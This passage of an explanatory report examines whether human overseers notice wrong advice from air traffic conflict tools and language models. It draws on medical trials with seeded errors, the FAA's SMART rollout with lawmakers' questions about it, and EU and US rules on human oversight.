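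Simulator sessions can maintain people's ability to solve a problem, but they are a poor guide to whether the same people would notice one on an uneventful shift, because people in a simulator expect trouble. Seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations that an organisation inserts to test its overseers, are a better test of whether people notice problems.

### Alerts that come in stages

A graded alert starts discreetly and becomes more insistent as the danger nears. The Maastricht centre already works in stages, as de Rooij and colleagues describe. A controller who suspects a conflict can select two aircraft and see how close they will come. If the software predicts a loss of separation within six minutes, an orange diamond appears in both aircraft's labels. A separate alert covers more immediate conflicts.

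In IJtsma and colleagues' experiment, the Delft simulator gave a visual warning 130 seconds before a predicted loss of separation and a second warning with sound at 60 seconds. Every participant had both warnings in every run, so the experiment does not show whether two warnings work better than one.

Staged alerts should help because most alerts need no action, as the FAA's data showed. A quiet first stage lets the controller finish a radio call before looking. But warning earlier means predicting further ahead, which produces more false alerts. Controllers might also get used to waiting for the audible alert, which would leave them less time than if they had acted on the first stage.

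When a controller has already solved a conflict, they can temporarily suppress the alert for that pair of aircraft. The software keeps monitoring the pair and restores the alert later. This avoids the danger of permanent suppression, which removed the altitude warning at Guam.

A timer alone would not be safe enough, because two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each close by 32 nautical miles in two minutes. The alert should also return early if the predicted passing distance shrinks after the controller silences it, or if either aircraft departs from its clearance. If these limits are too strict, though, they will create new nuisance alerts. Only a trial could show how controllers respond when a silenced alert returns.

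### Watching the controller's eyes

Software can also try to detect when a controller has missed a warning. In *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, Li and Li tracked the eyes of 26 people in a simulation. They distinguished between not looking at a warning, looking at it without taking it in, and misunderstanding it. This distinction is useful because a brighter signal might help someone who has not looked, but it will not help someone who has misunderstood.

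Li and Li trained seven machine-learning models to use eye movements to distinguish these three failures from correct detection and from each other. The best model was right 74 percent of the time. This is promising for four possible outcomes, but a reminder system would need to do better because controllers notice most warnings.

Suppose a controller misses 5 of every 100 warnings, and the software correctly identifies 74 percent of the missed warnings and 74 percent of the noticed ones. The software would catch about four of the five misses but also give about 25 needless reminders about warnings the controller had seen, so only about one reminder in eight would be useful. The real share could be lower, since correct detection was one of the harder outcomes to recognise.

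The experiment tested only recognition, so it cannot show whether reminders would improve controllers' responses. The Hungarian trial of visual cues did try to guide controllers' attention, but its favourable result came from five people's own reports. A system that looks for warnings controllers have missed cannot help when the conflict software fails to issue a warning.

### Measures that get in each other's way

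Several of these remedies use up the attention they are meant to protect. Prompts, explanations, graded alerts and reminders would give a controller four more things to look at besides the traffic. Each might pass a trial on its own and still do harm when combined with the others. An organisation would do better to start with measures that add nothing to a busy shift, such as simulator practice and clearer displays of information controllers already need, and to test any interruption by comparing the job with and without it.

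The evidence is also stronger for some measures than for others. Working controllers took part in the trials of alertness-based automation, shared flights and explanations, and some took part in the trials of the side view. Only students and staff tested the prompts and the aid that responds to poor decisions. The evidence for helping people deal with wrong advice is strongest for the side view. The prompts improved only ratings, and the explanations did not reliably improve ratings or anything else.

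| Remedy | Problem addressed | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation that hands work back | Low alertness | 14 working controllers stayed more involved than with fixed high automation | Electrodes; may add work at a bad moment |
| Automation that adds help | Overload and poor decisions | 18 students and staff had fewer conflicts, but no significant fall in workload | Frustration; less practice |
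| Awareness prompts | Passive monitoring | 8 students and staff had a smaller jump in workload, but controlled traffic no better | Frequent interruptions |
| Shared allocation of flights | Loss of practice | Working controllers preferred division by interaction; small efficiency gain | Mixed conflicts; less attention to delegated flights |
| Side view of traffic | Wrong advice that is hard to check | People with control experience coped better with the aid's first failure | Another display; helps only with errors it makes visible |
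| Explanations of advice | Advice that is hard to judge | No significant overall effect among working controllers | More to read |
| Failure training | Unwarranted reliance | One failure was not enough; teaching a tool's limits helped 8 novices when busy | Training time |
| Refresher simulation | Skill decay | Indirect, from research on how skills fade | Staff time |
| Graded alerts and expiring suppression | Useless interruptions | Field data show the problem; Maastricht uses staged alerts | Waiting for the last stage; repeated alerts |
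| Gaze-based monitoring | Missed warnings | Software classified 74 percent of outcomes correctly for 26 people | Needless reminders; constant recording |

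## How does advice from a language model differ from the tools tested in air traffic control?

A conflict detector predicts only whether two aircraft will come too close to each other. A language-model adviser takes whatever someone types and may respond with a diagnosis, a delay plan or a page of reasons. Evidence about people who oversee conflict detectors therefore may not apply to people who oversee language models.

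The table compares the two tools. The last column is inference, because nobody appears to have tested the same people with both.

| Property | Conflict detector | Language-model adviser | Likely effect on the air traffic findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of questions | One | Almost any | Stronger for problems the machine leaves out |
| Form of the output | A pair of aircraft, a time and a distance | Fluent text that can be partly right | Stronger for wrong advice; findings on alert thresholds mostly inapplicable |
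| Stability between versions | Rules stay the same until engineers change them | Suppliers replace models several times a year | Weaker where people relied on long experience of a tool |
| Dependence on wording | None | Answers can change with the wording | Stronger for errors that person and machine share |
| Clustering of errors | Often has a traceable cause, such as a wrong height | Causes are harder to trace | Weaker for the benefit of teaching people a tool's limits |
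| Readable confidence | A predicted distance that the controller can check on the radar | Mostly tone, which is a poor guide | Stronger for wrong advice |
| Open to questions | Hardly | Yes | Weaker, if people ask |

### Why these differences matter

A controller knows what a conflict detector looks for and what it ignores. A language model that answers almost any question has no such clear boundary, so its user has less idea of what it may have left out. In a medical study, *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 24 AI systems 100 cases based on questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Acting on the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. These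 omissions resemble conflicts missing from a detector's list, which controllers were poor at catching.

The form of a language model's advice makes oversight harder to score. A controller accepts or rejects a suggested turn, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For example, someone who accepts four good recommendations and a dangerous fifth has missed the error but hasn't simply followed the machine.

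*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) names two other differences from conventional automated advice: language models add fluent explanations, which make the advice more believable, and they use the same confident tone on every subject. These differences seem likely to worsen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly.

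People also need time to learn when a tool goes wrong. In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study, British controllers kept learning this as part of their daily work. A new version of a language model could make some of what its users have learned out of date, even if the model's overall score stayed the same.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting information from controllers' instructions and on judging read-backs, in which pilots repeat a clearance. Two models scored almost the same on the first task, 0.338 and 0.343 out of 1, but one understated the danger of a read-back in 45.9 percent of examples and the other in 4.9 percent. An organisation that swapped one for the other because of their similar extraction scores would unknowingly change how often its overseers had to catch an understated danger.

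A language model's advice can depend on how the question is worded, and the overseer often chooses the wording. In the medical cases, every model did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the advice. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models became much less accurate when a simulated patient described the problem in a biased way. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians can also push a model toward either accurate or harmful advice. An overseer who includes a wrong idea in the question may therefore get it back as advice and mistake this for independent agreement. The controller who forgot to type in a climb had a similar problem, since one lapse misled both the controller and the machine.

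A conflict system's errors can have a cause that people learn to recognise, such as the duplicate aircraft behind most of the false alerts in West Africa. Language models' errors are not random either. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models that reviewed their own work. This suggests that the companies' models make partly different errors, so a second model may catch some that the first missed. But the finding doesn't give the overseer a simple rule for when to suspect an error.

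People may struggle to tell from a language model's advice whether it is wrong. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people soon learned to rely less on an inaccurate model, but only after the researchers had told them the right answer in every round. The experiment found no sign that they could tell good advice from bad from the model's arguments. Air traffic controllers usually see within minutes whether two aircraft stay apart, but a doctor using a language model may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Experience therefore probably corrects the doctor's misplaced trust more slowly.

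An overseer can question a language model, which hardly any air traffic tool allows, but this can help only if people do it. When physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial used the model, they averaged 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and those who sent more messages did not do better.

### Language models in air traffic research

Most air traffic studies of language models have used simulated traffic or recorded speech, without controllers who had to act on the advice. *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024) described an agent, meaning a model that acts through software, that solved all but one of 120 simulated conflicts, some involving four aircraft.

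In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, a NASA project, Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, to steer one aircraft past five others. It succeeded in up to 96.1 percent of runs, compared with 65.9 percent for a baseline. The task was much easier than a controller's job, because other software found the conflicts and the model only chose among five changes of heading. A separate part of the system translated controller-style commands for the simulator with 71 percent accuracy. No controllers took part, and the team intends such agents to stand in for controllers in simulations, where experts' time is expensive.

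Language models are better at sounding like a controller than at giving the right instruction. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026) tested nine models in the role of controller for a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay. Another language model graded their replies from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.1 for call signs and for brevity, but 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who regraded 180 replies gave higher scores, but correctness still scored lowest. The models could not see the traffic, so the low scores partly reflect missing information. A pilot helped write the models' instructions, but no controllers worked with the models.

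In the same study, errors built up over a conversation. The longest and strictest instructions made models answer "Roger" when they should have given the pilot an instruction. Each "Roger" stayed in the conversation and made another more likely. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, most of the lost performance returned. An overseer who notices one strange answer in a long conversation therefore has reason to check the later ones.

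Other designs give the language model a smaller role. In *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (2025), Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center had conventional software find solutions to a conflict and a language model remove or rank them according to preferences that controllers could state in ordinary words. This might reduce the disagreements about taste seen in MUFASA. The model handled most cases correctly, but the team used only synthetic data. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), which concerns small drones, notes that restricting a model to filtering and ranking preserves the underlying software's safety guarantees. It also lists invented facts, slow answers and sensitivity to wording as recurring problems in this research.

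A language model placed on top of a reliable tool can ignore the tool's correct answers, though. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) tested this arrangement with industrial fault detectors and no human participants. In the process-plant experiment, the model's most common error was failing to use a correct answer from the detector. Telling the models explicitly how to choose between sources made them accept fewer of the detector's wrong answers but also ignore more of its correct ones. Controllers face the same trade-off between following bad advice and rejecting good advice. If a conflict detector's warnings went through a language model first, the controller might never see a correct warning that the model had discarded.

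Traffic flow managers have more time to check advice than controllers who separate aircraft. In *Aerospace America*, the journalist Keith Button describes ChatATC, an assistant built by the University of Michigan and its partners. The team trained it on 86,842 records of ground delay programs, which hold flights at their departure airports when the destination is short of capacity. It answers questions about past programs but sometimes gets them wrong, and its developers warn against using it for decisions. An FAA traffic management officer inspired the project and joined the team, but the team had not yet done its planned research with a wider group of traffic managers. A former FAA vice president told Button he doubted that managers needed the help, because he considered such programs relatively easy to write.

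He was more positive about the team's second tool, which generates disruptions for training exercises. *AirTrafficGen*, by Gould, De Ath and colleagues, also uses language models to generate scenarios for training controllers. An instructor can check these scenarios before anyone relies on them, and having more varied ones could reduce the time needed to prepare refresher practice. The Michigan team estimates that a person needs 15 to 20 hours to write one such script.

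The closest study of controllers judging AI agents did not involve language models. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), British controllers watched two agents handle simulated traffic and commented aloud. One agent followed rules, and the other calculated the best plan for several aircraft together. The display marked which other aircraft each agent had taken into account.

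This helped the controllers find faults. They saw, for example, that the rule-based agent treated an aircraft as a problem when it was catching up with another by only 12 knots, too slowly to matter. They found the second agent's complete plans useful but hard to take in. Their trust fell as they saw repeated mistakes. But they were watching for faults and had no traffic of their own to handle, so the study doesn't show what they would notice on a working shift. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and report comments, not error rates.

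### Doctors who received right and wrong advice

No published experiment appears to have given controllers deliberately wrong advice from a language model. The best evidence comes from medicine, and the most direct trial is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial, run in 2025, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the advice was error-free. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

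Assessors scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which advice the physician had received. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed set. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with the flawed set.

Those averages understate the harm, because the physicians given flawed advice still received sound advice in three of their six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice were right in about 62 percent of the other three, which is 29 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without the model, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with bad advice than with none, as Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers did with a faulty aid. It also can't measure the benefit of the 20-hour course, because everyone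 took it, but the training clearly did not remove the problem.

Three other experiments used the models' own errors:

- Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could change their own.
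- Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection, an assistant listened and displayed suggestions.
- Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with no advice or with advice in one of three formats.

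| Experiment | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | Doctors who had been right kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62.3% (right answer among up to three) | 74.6% | 55.8% gave the model's wrong diagnosis, compared with 38.8% who could not see it |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Baseline | 2.5 to 12.2 percentage points higher | 25% to 80% followed it, depending on the format and the explanation |

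As with conflict aids, the model's advice helped on average, but users accepted some of its errors. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who saw the model's answer corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant in the background when doctors could not see it. This is a valuable check, because it shows that doctors often made the model's mistake by themselves. Without it, someone might have blamed the assistant for all of the 55.8 percent, when about two-thirds of that would probably have happened anyway. The remaining difference could be chance. The overlap also suggests that cases that mislead the model tend to mislead doctors, which makes the doctor a less independent check. (One of the affiliations listed on the paper is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.)

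People can over-rely on wrong advice even when it doesn't come from a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. No comparable trial has isolated the effect of fluent text on over-reliance.

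Doctors also fail to use good advice, much as controllers reject correct solutions. In a 2024 trial summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with a model managed patients better in a 2025 trial, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs.

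In Wu and colleagues' randomised trial, 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. They did better when they could use AI, but they lost some of the benefit by leaving out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made in their conversations. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's recommendations from those conversations alone. This calculation includes the model's bad recommendations too, so the physicians' own judgement must have contributed something the model lacked.

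### Explanations, sources and warnings

Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step explanations help doctors find a model's errors. Radiologists given these explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and 7.2 points more than those given a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But the step-by-step advice was also correct more often, in 80 percent of cases instead of 75.

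When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30 percent of the time if it gave step-by-step reasons and 25 to 31 percent of the time if it gave only a diagnosis, so there is no evidence here that the reasons helped them detect errors. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. Another analysis, limited to cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant advantage.

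A ranked list of five diagnoses did worst. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists still followed it in 63 to 80 percent of cases. They mostly seem to have taken the top entry rather than comparing the alternatives. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers either. These results resemble those of Westin and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit to controllers from fuller explanations.

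Sources can mislead as well as help. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw no such support. The comparison was not randomised, and the wrong answers with convincing sources may have come from harder questions. The doctors also had good reason to value sources, since the model was right on 92.9 percent of questions where its sources supported the answer and 65.8 percent where they did not.

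There is little evidence that general warnings about model errors work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". It also describes a study of 77 people who used a model in which researchers had planted plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it most copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly, and some accepted false statements after hesitating over them. A warning that the model can be wrong does not help someone who already suspects an error but has no quick way to check it. In air traffic control, the side view of the traffic gave people such a check.

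### The case against the analogy

The doctors in the error-based trials used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama 4. Newer models are stronger and make fewer errors. In Chanda and colleagues' tests without doctors, GPT-5 answered 92.7 percent of dermatology questions correctly without looking up sources, while the weakest model answered 76.9 percent correctly. But on open questions from case reports published after its training, GPT-5 answered only 80.5 percent correctly, even with sources. A model's score on familiar material may therefore be a poor predictor of how often an overseer will encounter its errors.

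As with conflict aids, fewer errors can make the whole system safer even if the overseer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a better model cuts the errors in 1,000 cases from 100 to 10, and the number the overseer catches falls from 60 to 2. Eight errors then get through instead of 40. An improvement that large is a good reason to use the newer model, but not to rely on the overseer, who now catches only two errors in 1,000 cases.

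In some tasks, the person may make the result worse. In Wu and colleagues' study, physicians scored below many AI systems working alone, even when they had AI help. This was less of a problem with conflict aids, because controllers still had to do much of the job themselves. If a model is better than its overseer at most of the work, the overseer is most useful when they have information the model lacks, such as what a patient said in the room or what a pilot has just requested.

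The two settings also differ in how much time people have to decide. Controllers in MUFASA had 15 seconds to judge a suggestion, while doctors with a written case have minutes and can look things up. Findings about rushed decisions therefore apply less when people consult a language model at their own pace, though they still apply when an overseer has a long queue of recommendations to approve.

The most promising difference is that a language model may catch the overseer's mistakes. The 110 answers that doctors corrected are good evidence for this in medicine. In air traffic control, the evidence comes from Chang and colleagues' 1,000 artificial read-backs. Forty controllers in China, Singapore and India rated how serious various errors would be, but none worked with a model. Before extra training, the models correctly judged whether a read-back was right in 71 to 79 percent of examples,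 only slightly better than the 70 percent they would have scored by calling every read-back wrong. After training on similar examples, three small models reached 93 to 95 percent.

A language model that checks for a controller's mistakes is in effect another alert system, so the evidence on false and nuisance alerts applies to it in full. Most real read-backs are correct, so even a good checker could produce many false alerts, as conflict alert systems do. If 1 read-back in 100 is wrong, and a model flags 95 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones, only about one in six of its alerts would be true.

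## What do current deployments and rules require of the human overseer?

In September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool that advises on traffic flow management, with people reviewing everything it recommends. The FAA's public statements about the tool, and most rules on human oversight, cover people's authority to reject bad advice much more fully than their ability to notice it. An organisation can grant that authority with a sentence in a manual, but it has to test people to find out whether they would notice bad advice.

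### What SMART does

The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), a press release of 22 June, announced a 12-year contract worth $875 million with Air Space Intelligence for two connected systems. One will be the new technical basis for the national command centre, which balances traffic with capacity. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), uses the same data to prevent congestion by adjusting schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

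SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. If it forecasts that an afternoon storm will push more flights into a sector than the controllers on duty can handle, FAA staff could recommend later departures or different routes. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart in flight, according to the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. The FAA also writes that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", by which it apparently means clashes between schedules and capacity, not two aircraft about to come too close.

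The FAA says SMART uses AI but does not call it a language model in either document. Some lawmakers fear that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information", as Johnsson (2026) reports in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*. "Hallucinate" usually refers to language models inventing facts, so it may not fit a system that forecasts traffic. Evidence on other traffic flow tools, such as the one in the FAA's experiment, is probably a better guide to SMART's risks.

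The project was ambitious, but its safety role and first use were to be limited. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a participant who said in May that it was not focused on "safety critical functions". In mid-June an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction", limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) adds that the agency had not yet named a supplier and still had to define key functions, but staff were using the tool 14 weeks later.

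### Who can decline a recommendation

Limited use of SMART began on 21 September with flights at Washington's three main airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), specialists at a SMART centre in Washington study the data and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facility responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

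This arrangement combines the knowledge of specialists, who can see the national forecast, with that of local managers, who may know that two controllers have just called in sick. But a manager who receives only a list of new departure times is unlikely to discover that the forecast behind them was wrong. It is unclear how much of the underlying data managers see.

Three sets of reviewers also catch fewer bad recommendations if the later ones rely on the earlier ones. Suppose the specialists, the command centre and the local manager would each catch half of the bad recommendations. If they judge independently, one bad recommendation in eight gets through. If the last two assume the specialists have done the checking and approve whatever reaches them, half get through.

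### The lawmakers' questions

On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline workers heard about the launch only days ahead or not at all. They also cited research on automation bias and noted that overwork makes it worse.

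Representative Don Beyer was among those who signed the request for a pause, even though a conversation with Bedford a week earlier had partly reassured him, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

The table lists the main questions alongside what the FAA and the Transportation Department have said publicly. The accountability question comes from Ryan's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (2026).

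| Subject | What the lawmakers asked | The public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Did the FAA complete its formal safety risk assessment? Did it skip or shorten any reviews? How did it check the models' accuracy? | Testing continues |
| Outages | How does SMART perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage? | SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system |
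| Training | What training did staff receive before the launch? | Training continues |
| Authority | How much weight should staff give a recommendation? Can they override one that their facility's leaders have accepted? | Staff review every recommendation, and local leaders can decline it |
| Accountability | Who is responsible if a recommendation contributes to an incident? | Controllers remain responsible for separation |
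| Evaluation | Which measurements will decide whether the trial has succeeded? | Average savings in time and fuel, but no stated standard for success |

Being able to override an accepted recommendation matters because conditions change. Suppose a manager agrees at noon to send ten extra flights through a sector at three o'clock. By then the storm has moved and the sector is short of staff. The sector's controllers may be the first to see that the plan no longer makes sense. They can still separate the aircraft, but if they need a manager's permission to drop the plan, they may have to handle too much traffic while they wait.

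The FAA's answer covers only the local leaders' decision. Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* also notes that the published material does not specify what training these leaders completed, how their competence was assessed, or what criteria they use to accept or reject a recommendation.

The lawmakers also asked whether staff record accepted and overridden recommendations in the national traffic management log. This record would be useful, but it would not show which recommendations were wrong. The lawmakers' questions on training and consultation did not cover whether the FAA had tested staff with wrong recommendations.

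Shepardson (2026) reports in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers remain in charge. This does not address the concern about automation bias, which is that the person in charge may accept bad advice. Participants in the FAA's traffic flow experiment were free to choose another route, but bad recommendations still lowered their scores when they were busy.

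It may be reasonable to require less evidence for SMART than for a tool that separates aircraft, because its users usually have hours to think and most bad recommendations would cause delays rather than danger. But a recommendation that overloads a sector could be dangerous, because controllers miss more conflicts in heavy traffic. An evaluation should therefore count overloaded sectors as well as minutes saved.

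### National use after 50 days

The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it more widely. Counted from 21 September, that period ends on 20 December. On 10 November, day 50, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to the airspace of all 22 American en route centres. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

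The FAA may have decided that 50 days of results were enough, or it may be continuing the evaluation on a larger scale. Either could be defensible if the agency had set a standard in advance and SMART had met it. The FAA has published no such standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether the early results justified the expansion.

According to FAA figures that Pope reports, SMART had helped staff find new routes for 180 flights, saving an average of about 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, and about 30 hours of flying time in all. The figures don't show how many recommendations staff declined, whether those recommendations were good, or whether the new routes made extra work for controllers elsewhere. Even large savings would not show that reviewers can catch errors, since an advisory system that is usually right saves time whether or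 not anyone checks its advice.

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, partly because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That separation helps keep technical faults from spreading, but a bad recommendation can still affect traffic if people approve it.

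On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, asking what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and how the agency would keep traffic moving if the software failed. They asked for a reply by 30 November. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they also raised possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. Such retaliation, if it occurred, matters for oversight because an agency learns about many of a tool's mistakes from the staff who use it. In October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee had already asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART.

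### What European rules require

In guidance published in 2024, the European regulator EASA sorted AI systems into three levels by how they share work with people.

| Level | What the system does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and interpret information | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps to choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out decisions and actions that the person directs | Monitors and can override everything |
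| 2B, collaboration | Works with the person towards a shared goal and can take some decisions | Shares authority and can step in |
| 3A and 3B | Decides and acts largely or entirely by itself | Supervises from a distance, or has no role |

EASA calls level 1 AI "assistance" and level 2 "human-AI teaming". A resolution advisory that a controller must approve and speak would probably count as level 1B, as would SMART if it were European. The requirements increase with the level, which makes sense for hazards caused by the machine acting on its own, but automation bias already appears at the lowest levels. In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, people missed the most conflicts when the aid that failed was one that only highlighted aircraft.

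In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data, and EASA planned a further proposal to apply them to particular parts of aviation. The agency wants developers to consider how people will work with a system and to explain its outputs in a way that suits the task. These requirements could make errors easier to find, but they do not set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that users must catch before a system enters service.

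The proposal is also meant to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
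- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or stop the system safely

This is unusually close to what research on controllers would recommend, and it covers detection as well as authority. The article sets no test or pass mark, though a strict regulator could argue that overseeing a system "effectively" requires catching a reasonable share of its errors, and ask for proof. A developer could try to comply with a clear display, a manual listing the system's limits, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. The warning would be weak protection, since errors in a language model's advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it also doesn't specify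 how to measure whether they notice errors.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by certain existing EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, the article will apply to air traffic control only indirectly. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic, but not air traffic. For aviation, the Act requires the European Commission to take Article 14 and related requirements into account when it writes safety rules about AI. The obligations of a controller's employer will therefore depend on those rules, so EASA's specifications matter more to a control centre than the wording of the Act.

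An older European rule may come closer to requiring evidence that controllers detect an adviser's errors. Before an air traffic provider changes its equipment, procedures or staffing, it must assess the change and document an argument that the service will remain safe. If the provider argues that a new adviser's errors are acceptable because controllers will catch nine out of ten, a regulator can ask how it knows. But if the provider argues that the adviser rarely errs, it may never have to test the controllers.

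### What American rules require

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on how federal agencies should use AI. According to the lawmakers' October letter, the memorandum treats AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects with an independent review, and train its operators sufficiently. The memorandum also calls for assessing the operators, which could include checking whether they notice wrong advice, but it does not require that check.

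The lawmakers asked whether the Transportation Department had classified SMART as high-impact. If the department decided that it is not, or waived any of the requirements, they want to see the written decision. SMART's recommendations affect how much traffic each controller has to handle, which supports classifying it as high-impact, though the department could argue that SMART plans traffic and does not control it. The memorandum would offer little protection if an agency could avoid it by leaving the last step to a person.

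The FAA's air traffic branch has its own safety management system, under which staff identify hazards, rate the risks, choose safeguards and monitor whether they work. The letter includes a request for the signed document that this process should have produced for SMART. If that document lists review by local managers as a safeguard against bad recommendations, the FAA should have evidence that managers catch them. If it doesn't list bad recommendations as a hazard, the FAA has assumed that a bad schedule cannot affect safety.

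The FAA also published a non-binding roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It warns against treating AI as a person and says responsibility should stay with the people and organisations that build and use it. It also distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. This matters to overseers because what they have learned about a tool's mistakes may no longer apply once the tool has changed. But the roadmap is mostly about showing that the AI itself is safe, and it does not set a way to measure how well a person checks it.

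| Rule or guidance | Authority to overrule | Evidence that overseers detect errors |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's levels and proposed specifications | Yes, in full up to level 2A | Not directly; the design should help people understand the output |
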